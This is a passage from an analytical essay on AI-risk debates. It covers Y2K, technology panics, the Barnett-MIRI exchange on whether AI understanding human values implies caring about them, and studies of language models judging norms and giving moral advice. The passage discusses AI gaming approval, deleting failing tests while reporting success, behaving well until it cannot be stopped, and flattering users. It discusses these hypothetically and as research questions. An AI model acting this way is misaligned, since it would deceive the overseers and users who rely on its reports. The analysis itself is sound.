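Nobody knows what the whole effort cost. The US Commerce Department estimated that American government and businesses spent about $100 billion. In the Office of International Information Programs' *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), John Koskinen, who led the American effort, guessed that this was about half of the world's total, but he mentioned other guesses for the total as high as $600 billion. Some of the money bought things that organizations would soon have needed anyway. Koskinen said that in 20% to 25% of cases, federal agencies took the chance to get rid of inefficient old systems.

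Some systems did fail. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, lists many reported faults, though the committee could not verify each one. Godiva's New York store lost its cash registers for up to three hours, and 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down. A fault at a bank delayed $50 million in Medicare payments by a day. Dialysis machines failed in Egyptian hospitals, and a ground station for an American intelligence satellite system broke down. The committee found no serious disruption anywhere. *Summary of the Report on the Computer Year 2000 Problem* (2000), by the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, likewise reports minor inconveniences and wrong dates in Japan but nothing major.

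The Senate committee judged that the spending had been necessary, but it had a stake in that conclusion because it had spent almost two years urging people to prepare. Quiggin, the main critic, also had a stake, since he had written in 1999 that the bug might never cause trouble. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) argues that most of the money was wasted, and notes that Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion and then published a 17-page report that never compared costs with benefits. Looking back after 25 years in *Y2K*, Quiggin found that hardly anyone had changed their mind.

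### Why a quiet New Year settles little

Koskinen thought it ironic that people doubted the danger because the repairs had worked. This is the prevention paradox, in which a warning looks mistaken because successful prevention left no disaster. But there is also no disaster when people spend billions on an imaginary danger. Quiggin suggests that managers understood this at the time. Anyone who recommended full repairs could claim credit for a quiet January, while anyone who recommended waiting risked the blame for every failure.

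A likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the rival explanation is true. A ratio near 1 means the observation barely helps to tell the two apart. The table uses invented numbers for someone who starts out thinking the danger was equally likely to be real or exaggerated, then learns one of three things.

| Observation (all numbers invented) | Probability if the danger was real | Probability if it was exaggerated | Likelihood ratio in favor of "exaggerated" | New probability of "exaggerated" |
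|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet New Year after full repairs | 90% | 99% | 1.1 | 52% |
| Quiet New Year without repairs | 20% | 95% | 4.75 | 83% |
| Quiet New Year in a country with a 50% chance of hidden protection | 55% | 97% | 1.8 | 64% |

A quiet day raises the estimate from 50% to only 52% if full repairs were made, but to 83% if none were, so critics of the spending are right to look for places that did nothing. The last row averages the first two to represent a country that seemed to do nothing but may have had protection that nobody counted. That doubt cuts the observation's effect on the estimate by more than half.

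### Countries that spent little

According to *Rankin On Thursday*, people who thought the money spent on Y2K had been wasted were citing Italy, the former Soviet bloc and the Third World as evidence soon after the date change.

Italy is the best case. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the body's head estimated later that year that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. The Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds* reported in September that senators feared breakdowns in countries including Italy, Russia and China. A British group advised travelers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around New Year. The evidence for South Korea is thinner. Anderson gathered from his contacts that companies there and in the Czech Republic were doing nothing, while British companies such as BT were spending £100 million or more on similar equipment.

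None of these countries suffered a serious breakdown. The Senate committee's unverified list includes courthouse computers that failed in Naples and Venice, an apartment building in South Korea that lost heat and hot water, and a broken boiler pump that left 8,900 people in the Russian Far East without heating. The entries for Japan and the United States are much longer, which may reflect better reporting.

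The committee noticed that 32 countries, including Germany and Britain, had officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had found some. Bennett told the Senate that many people abroad were too embarrassed to discuss their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. People could hide a faulty payroll out of embarrassment, but hardly a national blackout, so the absence of large failures is solid evidence.

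The comparison is a natural experiment, in which circumstances rather than a researcher gave different groups different treatment, but it is a rough one because the countries differed in more than their spending. Koskinen said developing countries avoided problems because their telephone and power systems were mostly analog and did not use dates. Quiggin accepts this for places with few computers but calls it absurd for Italy. He adds that countries with older machines should have suffered more, because the bug was worst in old programs.

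Late repairs and what others had already learned explain Italy better. The Senate committee thought it had underestimated the work countries did in the last two months of 1999. By then they could skip a lot of work. For example, engineers had at first feared that elevators would fail, but about a year of testing showed they would not, so late starters didn't need to worry about them. Multinational companies also helped. *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse* mentions that Motorola paid overtime for support that kept paging and radio networks in Italy working. Some countries set their computers' clocks back, which postponed the problem.

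Repairs also became far cheaper. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations and the World Bank set up to coordinate the work, reported that in 1996 people expected to pay $1 to $2 to repair each line of code on a large business computer. Automated tools cut this to a few cents.

The falling price makes spending a poor measure of work done. The Center compared spending in 50 countries, adjusted for how many automated systems each had, and its index ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, a 159-fold difference. But the price per line of code fell fiftyfold, from $1.50 to 3 cents, so a country that started late could have done the same work for a small fraction of the cost.

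Quiggin replies that if Italy could rely on other people's work, Australia should have done the same. That's good advice for one medium-sized country, but only if others make the repairs first. Koskinen also doubted that the big banks, with millions of lines of code each, could have waited until 1999 and still finished in time. The comparison between countries makes it likely that many paid for more checking than they needed, but it is much weaker evidence of what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything.

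### Comparing machines

Comparing individual systems avoids most of these problems, because two users of the same program may differ mainly in whether they installed the fix. The Senate committee listed several who hadn't. A small trucking firm in Portland could not open its accounts because it had skipped an upgrade to its business software. Merchants who ignored a free upgrade to a card payment program charged customers twice. In Kazakhstan, air conditioning and elevator controls failed in government buildings that lacked the manufacturer's upgrade. The bug in these programs was real, but people could repair the damage.

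Large organizations found the Y2K bug in more important systems. Koskinen cited an estimate from Los Angeles County that, without repairs, about 60% of its systems would have stopped, leaving it unable to pay its staff or send out benefits. He also believed the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened. He had a strong reason to defend the program he had run, and nobody can check what would have happened. Still, both examples involve software full of dates, where engineers could demonstrate the fault by setting a test computer's clock forward.

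Experts badly overestimated how many embedded chips would fail. In late 1998 and early 1999, they projected that 2% to 3% would, but tests in the last quarter of 1999 put the figure at 0.001%. Koskinen thought the world had at least 30 billion such chips, so the first estimate implies at least 600 million failures and the second about 300,000. Repairs can't explain the gap, because the lower figure comes from testing the chips, not from counting failures after New Year.

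Small organizations also had less to fear than governments told them. In 1999 the University of Cambridge surveyed the systems across its departments and colleges, including hospital laboratories, particle accelerators and student kitchens. Three weeks before the new year, Anderson, who sat on the university's Y2K committee, reported that none of the bugs found so far would have had a serious impact even if ignored until January. If an electronic door system failed, for example, someone could fit a metal lock in half an hour.

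His report is unusually good evidence because he wrote it before he could have known the outcome. The survey also changed his mind, since in July 1998 he had given only a 20% chance that Y2K would do no measurable damage to the economy. The evidence is limited, though, because suppliers had already delivered patches for the university's most expensive machines, and he still thought that a large bank might fail.

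Y2K was several warnings under one name. The warning about large financial systems was sound, but those about chips and small firms were exaggerated. Counting Y2K as only a false alarm, or only an averted disaster, ignores part of the record.

Y2K programmers also had advantages that AI researchers lack. They knew what the fault was, when it would occur and how to repair it, and they could test systems for the date in advance. Nobody has a comparable description of how a very capable AI system might go wrong, so the success of the Y2K repairs is weak evidence that people will deal with AI in time. Skeptics can fairly cite the chips, because experts who had not yet tested the machines overestimated the failure rate more than a thousandfold.

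Quiggin's cheaper policy, "fix on failure", is also close to LeCun's trust in trial and error. But Quiggin made an exception for critical systems that have to run continuously, and the two sides of the AI debate disagree about whether anyone would still be able to fix an AI system after it failed.

### Railway madness, novels and television

Skeptics often list Y2K alongside earlier technology panics. The investor Sarah Guo told a New York Times conference in 2024 that people had once regarded everything from trains to electricity as the end of the world. Some Victorian doctors thought that the speed and jolting of trains could injure the brain, and newspapers ran stories about passengers who suddenly went mad in their compartments. In the 18th century, critics had warned that novels would corrupt the young, and later generations said similar things about radio, comic books, television and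 video games. These fears were sincere, but none of them was about the end of the world.

The psychologist Amy Orben gave the best-known account of the pattern in a 2020 paper, *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*. One of her examples is a 1941 study in which a pediatrician concluded that more than half of the children she examined were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Orben describes a cycle with four stages:

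1. A new technology spreads, usually among young people, and worry about it grows into a panic.
2. Politicians take up the worry and pass the question to scientists.
3. The scientists start again from the beginning, because they have no theory to carry over from the last technology.
4. Their answers come too slowly to guide policy, and by then a newer technology has caught the public's attention.

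Skeptics misread this cycle when they cite it as proof that such fears are false. In Orben's account, research fails to settle the question and people move on without an answer. Radio may well have been harmless, but the end of the panic doesn't show that it was. The cycle also concerns children's habits and well-being, and Orben built it to explain why research on each new technology makes so little progress. It includes no estimate of how often warnings about a technology turn out to be right.

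### What the lists leave out

People usually compile lists of technology panics by looking for old alarms that now seem foolish. Such lists are bound to make the alarms look unfounded, because people don't remember a fear as a panic if it proved correct. Sociologists have had the same problem with the term "moral panic", which comes from studies of British youth gangs. Quiggin recounts one critic's objection that people who use the term have assumed from the start that the fear is overstated.

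Skeptics' lists of past technology panics rarely include leaded gasoline. In 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that it would slowly poison the public. Companies sold it anyway, and drivers in Algeria could still buy it in 2021. British factory inspectors described the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, a century before Britain banned the last type. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer. Scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed two years later to cut CFC production.

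In 2013, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms about health and the environment for the European Environment Agency and accepted only four as genuine false alarms. The rest included real risks, unsettled scientific questions, and alarms that never led to regulation. The agency favors precaution, and other judges might have accepted more. Even so, the count shows how much a warning's reputation as a false alarm can depend on who compiled the list.

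Neither asbestos nor railway madness shows whether AI is dangerous. Asbestos kills individuals who are exposed to it, and nobody expected it to end humanity. The CFC case is closer to AI risk, because the danger was global and scientists predicted it from theory before anyone had observed the ozone hole. It refutes the claim that large-scale warnings about technology are always wrong.

### Apocalypse as a genre

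A stronger version of the skeptics' argument leaves out trains and novels and considers only predictions of general ruin. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, makes it briefly in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. He calls AI the latest in a series of panics, "all of which have proven to be wrong". His examples include a magazine's announcement in 1964 that the age of famine had begun, and later claims that the earth, which now has about eight billion people, could not support four billion.

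These two are good examples for skeptics, because respectable people predicted large-scale catastrophe and were wrong. Lewis's pandemic example is much weaker. Lewis mocks a pundit who said in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, and answers that Covid-19 killed seven million, which is roughly the number of confirmed deaths. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused almost 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the pundit was much closer than Lewis allows.

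Lewis also leaves the warning about nuclear war, the only one he believes, off his list of panics, which is why the list contains only false alarms. He considers nuclear war a real existential threat and the model for all the imaginary ones, so he can hardly object in principle to the idea that a technology could destroy civilization.

Ben Landau-Taylor makes the most careful case in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (April 2026). Contrary to Guo, he finds no popular fear of a technological apocalypse during the Industrial Revolution, or when trains and electric light spread in the late 19th century. The fear took hold after the First World War. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilization, mainly through attacks from the air. The Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's people, which Landau-Taylor estimates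 is roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War. Later generations feared fallout, overpopulation, exhausted resources, nuclear winter and an uninhabitably hot planet.

He thinks these fears develop in the same way. Intellectuals first describe something that would destroy civilization if it went far enough, and their reasoning is usually sound given their assumptions. Some of them then use looser arguments to vividly describe it happening soon. Activists, journalists and novelists drop the remaining caveats. After 20 or 30 years the public loses interest, though no one has refuted the original argument.

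If people embrace stories of doom whether or not the arguments are good, the popularity of such a story is poor evidence for it. In the terms of the Y2K table, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, so it barely changes the probability of the danger. The demand for these stories is therefore a reason to ignore how popular a prediction is, but it doesn't show that the danger is small. Landau-Taylor accepts this when he writes that each prediction should be judged separately on its technical merits.

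His history also runs into the prevention paradox. He counts pollution among the failed apocalypses because the normal operation of industry could solve it. But in the same passage he explains that most wealthy countries made companies install cleaner technology in the 1970s, and that manufacturers replaced CFCs with safer substitutes. Those governments were responding to warnings, so clean rivers alone can't prove that the warnings were exaggerated, although the ones that said pollution would make the planet uninhabitable probably were.

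### Which replies work

People concerned about AI answer these lists in several ways. A good answer should distinguish sound warnings from foolish ones, so it can't be one that would excuse any failed prediction.

The simplest reply is that past alarms were about limited harms. That is true of railway madness and of electricity, where New Yorkers in the 1880s had good reason to fear the overhead wires that were killing people. But Baldwin's warning and the predictions of worldwide famine concerned whole civilizations.

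Others reply that some alarmists were right about what people would lose. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story in which a king warns that writing will weaken memory, and few people today can recite long poems. A critic who predicted a particular loss deserves credit if it happened, but a later decline in reciting verse doesn't vindicate a critic who said that novels would ruin the nation. The reply also has little to do with predictions of extinction, which are a different kind of claim from predictions about what a society will value.

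A subtler reply is that nobody survives an extinction to observe it. Suppose ten past technologies had each carried a 10% chance of killing everyone. Humanity would have survived all ten about 35% of the time, and whenever it did, the survivors would remember ten false alarms. A perfect record of survival is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

The point is correct, but people can use it to protect any claim. In 2008 two men sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the earth. They too could have argued that survival proves nothing. Physicists answered with evidence that doesn't depend on anyone having survived. Cosmic rays strike dense stars with more energy than the collider produces, and astronomers can still see those stars.

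Survivors can also count the disasters that fell short of extinction. If new technologies often came close to ending humanity, several technological disasters should have killed a quarter of the world's people, and none has. This is modest evidence for the skeptics' view, but it is weaker evidence about a danger with no intermediate stage, such as an AI system that behaves well until nobody can stop it.

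The argument that a disaster didn't happen because people prevented it works only when someone can point to the preventive work and to what happened where it was missing. For Y2K, they can point to the firms that skipped their upgrades, and for CFCs, to the ozone hole. Without such a comparison, anyone who predicted a disaster that didn't happen could claim that worrying about it prevented it.

### The crying-wolf charge and GPT-2

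Some skeptics say that AI safety advocates have their own record of false alarms. Their usual example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company released a small version and withheld the full one, saying it feared people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and produce spam. Newspapers reported that OpenAI had built a system too dangerous to release. OpenAI published larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

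GPT-2 was weak by the standards of later models, and the alarm over it now looks comical. OpenAI's defenders can argue that the delay prevented harm by giving people time to prepare. There is a good test of that claim, because in August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University built their own copy of the full model and put it online, more than two months before OpenAI released its own. Anyone could have misused it in that time, but no wave of abuse followed, so the alarm was exaggerated as a warning about that particular model.

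When OpenAI delayed GPT-2, it listed ordinary abuses, said nothing about extinction, and described the delay as an experiment that might turn out to be a mistake. The episode therefore wasn't a failed prediction of catastrophe. By 2023 people were using much stronger models to fill fake news sites. That supports the general worry, but it doesn't make the company right about GPT-2, just as progress in reading scans doesn't make Hinton's five-year forecast about radiologists correct.

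Critics also treat calls for regulation as if they were forecasts. The open letter of March 2023 asked laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4. It gave no date for a disaster, so the absence of one since then doesn't refute it. People can reasonably want precautions against something they think unlikely. But careless proposals do damage credibility. In 2023 The Future Society, a policy group, suggested strict controls starting at a level of computing power that freely available models had already passed.

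False alarms and quiet outcomes may both make people less watchful. Noonan argues in *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It's Real* that the calm of January 2000 left people too relaxed about later harms from computers, such as addictive products for children. She offers no evidence that Y2K was the cause, and people had plenty of other reasons to welcome social media.

Skeptics have a better complaint that people worried about AI seldom make predictions that could fail. Palladium notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who did most to spread the fear of extinction by AI, refuses on principle to say when it might happen. His refusal is honest if nobody can know the date. But having few failed doomsday dates doesn't give AI safety advocates a good record, because most of them have never named a date.

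## Experiments on whether language models understand human norms

Many skeptics think that people worried about AI made one testable prediction, about common sense, and that it failed. For years, people worried about AI illustrated the danger with machines that follow a request literally, with disastrous results. Language models now usually grasp what a person meant, and researchers have tested how well they judge everyday conduct and moral dilemmas. These controlled tests are a better kind of evidence than old forecasts or panics because other researchers can repeat them. Whether the tests refute the people worried about AI depends on what those people had claimed.

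### The literal-minded wish

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump. It contains a time machine that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs, and its owner can make an outcome more likely by giving it a lower chance of a reset. If a coin landing heads has a 99% chance of causing a reset and tails has a 1% chance, the odds become 99 to 1 in favor of tails.

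The owner, who uses a wheelchair, wants to save his mother from a burning building. The pump can't take instructions in English, so he shows it her photograph and sets it so that a reset becomes less likely the further she gets from the building's center. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each fix still allows other disasters, because he also cares about her health, her state of mind, the family dog and much else. Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

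Bostrom developed the worry in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to the book, summarizes his example of an AI whose makers ask it to make people smile. The AI alters their facial muscles or brain chemistry and ignores the things that normally make people happy. Bostrom also considered the objection that a machine that clever would know what its makers meant. He answered that it would, but its goal would still be to make people smile.

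### Barnett's argument

In October 2023 Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about AI forecasting, argued that GPT-4 should make some of these writers more hopeful. He had in mind Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the later name of the Singularity Institute. His argument has four steps:

1. To build an AI that pursues good outcomes, engineers need a way of telling good outcomes from bad ones that a machine can use. MIRI's writers called this value identification and expected it to be hard, because human values are complex.
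2. GPT-4 can tell good outcomes from bad about as well as an ordinary person. Anyone can describe an outcome to it, ask whether it is good and get a sensible answer.
3. Engineers could therefore use the answers of such a model as a measure of value for another system to maximize.
4. This part of the problem has proved easier than MIRI expected, so alignment as a whole should look somewhat easier too.

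Barnett was writing about an AI that people can ask to judge outcomes. He repeatedly warned readers that he was not claiming MIRI expected AI never to understand human values. A machine might understand those values perfectly and still lie about them or stay silent, which would not help its makers, whereas GPT-4 gives its judgments in plain English when asked. He also accepted that having an AI that judges outcomes well would not make any other system care about its judgments.

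Some of his best evidence comes from a talk Soares gave in 2017 about the cartoon in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this fairly realistic for a fictional picture of AI. The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about. He also distinguished finding the right objective from making a machine pursue it, and said both needed work.

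### Knowing and caring

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people approve of. He thinks the complexity of human values makes it hard to get an AI to share them. In his view, an AI that learns to predict the world will learn what people want, just as it will learn chemistry, because accurate beliefs improve its predictions. Nothing comparable ensures that it will want those things itself, and the more detail its goals need, the less likely they are to be right by chance.

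Bensinger had made this distinction in the title of a 2013 essay, "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care". Soares illustrated it in 2015 with contraception, a standard example among people concerned about AI risk. People who learn that evolution shaped sex for reproduction don't conclude that they should stop using contraceptives.

In reply to Barnett, Bensinger compared consulting GPT-4 to phoning a stranger and asking what is good. Both instructions are short enough to program, but he didn't think either brought alignment much closer. Another participant objected that a stranger would be slower than the AI and would lack context, while engineers could build a language model into the system.

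Soares doubted that GPT-4's judgement was good enough for the purpose. He thinks the hard part is finding a goal that stays good when something very powerful pursues it to the limit, whereas it is easy to see that someone should call an ambulance when a woman is in labor and the car has a flat tire. For example, a powerful system might test whether its goal was to do what people value or to get their approval by building something that looked wonderful to them but wasn't, and seeing whether they rewarded it. People's answers to ordinary dilemmas would never have distinguished the two goals. Barnett is more confident that people can stay in control of such a system, because checking work is usually easier than doing it and tools without goals of their own can help.

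The two sides also mean different things by "human values". Barnett means roughly what people say they value when asked. Yudkowsky's fullest definition is what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for much longer, which he calls coherent extrapolated volition. GPT-4 can report ordinary opinion, but nobody knows how to check whether a model has correctly identified what humanity would want under those conditions.

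That difference explains much of the disagreement, but Barnett has a strong reply. MIRI's writers recommended starting with more limited systems that would each do one job, such as curing cancer without harming patients. Ordinary judgement provides much of what is needed to explain such a job to a system, yet they expected even that explanation to be difficult.

### What the old texts support

It is easier to settle who predicted what by taking the claims separately.

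| Claim | Did the concerned make it? | What language models show |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence would not understand what people want | Yudkowsky and Bostrom denied it, but some popular writing suggested it | Much weaker systems already understand a great deal |
| No short rule captures everything people value | Yes, in the 2007 essay | Nothing against it, since models learned from vast amounts of text |
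| Before AI is very powerful, people will struggle to get a usable judge of outcomes | Partly, as in Soares's 2017 talk | Too pessimistic about ordinary cases |
| People will struggle to make a powerful AI act on good values | Yes, throughout | Little, if the test consists only of questions about norms |

In a note added to his 2007 essay in May 2024, Yudkowsky explained that the essay is about algorithmic complexity, which here means the length of the shortest description that would determine every judgement a person would make. He wrote that this description matters because a superintelligence would have to want what it describes. The essay supports his account, because the Outcome Pump in its story has no mind and so can't show what an intelligent machine would fail to understand.

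A 2012 introduction for general readers, *value is complex and fragile*, uses the same story to make a different point. It compares an advanced AI to the Outcome Pump and warns that a mind that did not evolve with ours "won't share our common sense. It wouldn't know what not to do." Skeptics who remember a prediction that machines would lack common sense are therefore remembering a real one, although the more careful writers had not made it.

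A better criticism of people concerned about AI risk is that they expected understanding to come too late to be useful. Bostrom's answer about smiles applies to a machine that is already superintelligent. Its makers had to choose its goal earlier, and his story assumes that they had no better way to specify happiness. If a machine understands happiness while it is still weak, its makers can try to use that understanding when they set its goal. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues conceded that neither of them had expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it matched people in general scientific ability. As Barnett says, they were wrong about the order.

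Soares remembers predicting, in late 2021 or early 2022, that ethical questions would be no harder for language models than other questions. He was right, but GPT-3 had already come out in 2020. His prediction is therefore evidence that GPT-4 did not surprise him, but not of what he expected in 2015.

### Predicting everyday norms

Barnett relied on his own impression of GPT-4's answers. The ETHICS benchmark had tested models on more than 130,000 moral examples since 2020, but newer experiments compare models with individual people.

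Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, used 555 Americans' ratings of how appropriate behaviors are in different situations, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. Pairing 37 behaviors with 15 situations gave 555 scenarios, which matches the number of participants by coincidence. Each person rated 50 scenarios from 0 to 9, which gave about 40 ratings per scenario. The researchers then asked GPT-4.5 five times to estimate the average American rating of each scenario.

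GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89% of the variation in the average ratings and missed them by 0.68 points on average, a smaller error than that of any of the 555 participants. When the researchers rounded the model's estimates to whole numbers, like the participants' ratings, it still beat 553 of the participants. With the same rounding, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat between 96% and 99% of them.

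The comparison favors the models because they had the easier task of predicting the average rating, while the participants gave their own ratings. Someone who sees nothing wrong with singing on a bus counted as inaccurate, even if he knew that most passengers would disagree. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting a shared norm, but they accept that future studies could ask people to predict the average too. The experiment supports Barnett's claim that people can consult a model about ordinary conduct and usually get a sound answer, but it doesn't prove that models know American norms better than almost every American.

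The mistakes matter more for his proposal to have another system maximize a model's verdicts. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.7, while people rated it 6.4, perhaps because they were thinking of hymns and scripture. It rated kissing at the movies 7.4, while people rated it 4.6. A system that searches hard for whatever a model rates highest will tend to find cases the model overrates, so a small average error does not make the model's verdicts safe to maximize. Engineers could use a second model to check the first, but the models' errors tended to go in the same direction, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.60. The experiment used ordinary scenarios and did not search for ones that would fool the models.

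### Advice on moral dilemmas

In September and October 2023, around the time Barnett was writing, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch tested GPT-4 on harder questions. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (2026) used 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They chose dilemmas published after GPT-4's release, so the model was unlikely to have seen his answers. They also gave it one of his replies as a guide to style.

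The 187 participants were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students and a panel of 18 academics and clergy. None knew whether Appiah or GPT-4 had written a given piece of advice. Those who rated the replies one at a time found the two sources about equally useful. Those who saw both replies together preferred GPT-4's in 57% of their choices: 60% for the online group, 51% for the students and 56% for the experts. Only 11 experts made this comparison, and their preference could easily be due to chance.

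A follow-up with 642 people examined trust. Before seeing any advice, 73% preferred to hear from a human expert. Among people who read both replies, 53% preferred the human's when the sources were labeled and 46% when they were not. Most of the initial distrust was therefore about the source rather than what GPT-4 wrote.

These results show that people find AI advice useful, but that advice can still be wrong, and readers may prefer advice that agrees with them. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, studied live conversations with GPT-5.5. Their experiment had 572 participants, some of whom served as advisers. The others decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity after talking to the model, one of these advisers or nobody.

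People rated GPT-5.5 as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. It also affirmed what they were inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. Yet the advice had no detectable effect on how much they donated. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice.

GPT-5.5's recommendations varied much more than people's donations did. When the researchers asked it directly how to divide the £97, it gave everything to charity in 20 out of 20 trials, both as a participant and as an adviser. In the live conversations where it named a sum, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues think the model adapted to what each person seemed to want.

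That may be fine, since a considerate adviser considers the other person's wishes. But anyone who had seen only the 20 direct answers would have badly mispredicted the model's advice to real people. The judgement a model gives a researcher in isolation may not be the one it acts on elsewhere. GPT-5.5 also had no money to give up, so even its live recommendations required no sacrifice.

### Where the judgements break down

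The group that tested American norms found much weaker results when it compared countries. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating of 150 scenarios in each of 90 societies. The actual ratings came from 25,422 people.

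All four models underestimated the differences between societies, by more than half on average. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behavior. The correlation between their estimates and the real ratings across societies averaged between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The models did best on kissing and flirting, and worst on ordinary acts such as talking or reading a newspaper.

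Asking in local languages helped only a little. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, but no model reproduced the difference between the two countries in either English or Arabic. When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States.

The surveys did not use representative samples, and on average 70% of the participants were students. That probably doesn't explain the result, because asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its accuracy. Newer models may do better. It is also unclear whether these models do worse than an ordinary person, which is Barnett's standard, because Eriksson and colleagues did not ask people in one country to guess the norms of the other 89, and most would probably do badly. But an AI system that millions of people use in many countries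 needs to know more about their norms than an ordinary person does.

Small changes in wording can change a model's moral advice, even within one culture. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with people on realistic dilemmas, using samples of 285, 474 and 491 people. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. But most of them leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Someone who asked whether to report a friend's fraud, and then whether to keep quiet about it, might get "no" both times. Cheung and colleagues think the bias probably comes from the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

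Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about the moral judgements of language models do not hold up.

Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, argues that the models favor certain words and positions in a list, while their judgement of the dilemma stays the same. If so, yes-or-no tests make models look less consistent than they are. This helps skeptics who say that models understand morality, but it does less for Barnett's proposal, which depends on the answers themselves. If a model's verdict changes with the wording, a system that maximizes the verdict can get a better score by changing the wording without changing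 the outcome.

### One result, two readings

One side can see a model's good performance as a refutation while the other finds nothing new in it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gave people a 50% chance of getting a usable judge of outcomes and, if they got one, a 20% chance of making a powerful AI act on its verdicts. The chance of doing both was 10%. If GPT-4's performance leads this person to raise the 50% to 95%, the combined chance almost doubles, to 19%. Someone who agreed on the 20% but already put the first chance at 95% was already at 19% and has no reason to change their estimate.

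Both people have reasoned correctly. They remain pessimistic because of their 20% figure, which a model's answers to moral questions barely change. An AI that intended to ignore human norms would have as much reason to learn them as one that intended to follow them, so accurate answers are about equally probable in either case and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. An optimist who put that figure at 90% would have gone from 45% to 86%. Soares sees the choice of a goal as less than a fifth of the problem, so he can accept most of what Barnett says about GPT-4 and remain almost as worried.

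Some optimists reject the distinction between knowing human preferences and caring about them for language models. GPT-4 usually follows instructions as the user intended, and they ask what evidence could show that it only predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. The challenge is fair because a claim that a system doesn't care should predict something about its behavior. Barnett likewise asked Soares to name a kind of moral judgement that people could make but models would still fail at by 2028.

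Soares suggested training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He doubted that it would propose an indirect goal, such as having the machines work out what people would want after careful reflection. He admitted that the experiment would only partly test the ability he had in mind. It would also test originality more than caring.

Better tests of moral understanding won't fill this gap either, because a model could understand a norm and still violate it, just as an embezzler can understand why theft is wrong. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and their co-authors warn of the "facsimile problem", in which a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of them works, they want evaluations to show how and why a model reaches its answer.

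A more useful experiment would compare what a model says about a norm with what it does when it is rewarded for breaking that norm. Researchers could ask a model whether a programmer who can't fix a fault may delete the test that detects it and report success. They could then give the same model a faulty program and reward it for passing the tests. If the model condemned the trick and then used it, that would show that knowing a norm is not enough to make a model follow it. If it refused, that would support the optimists, particularly if the refusal came from human feedback training and held up across many tasks. People worried about AI risk could still answer that the model might behave differently once nobody could correct it.

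## Human feedback training in deployed systems

A model that knows what people approve of may not act on that knowledge, so developers train it to. Their best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and its success is the example optimists rely on most. It concerns what AI models do, whereas Y2K didn't involve AI and tests of moral knowledge measure only what models know. Most of the evidence comes from observing products in use, so it is realistic but hard to interpret, because companies change many things at once and publish only some of what they find.

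### How the training works

A language model begins by learning to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. At that stage it may continue a question with an answer or with five more questions, because both occur in the text it learned from. RLHF makes it favor the continuations people want, in three steps:

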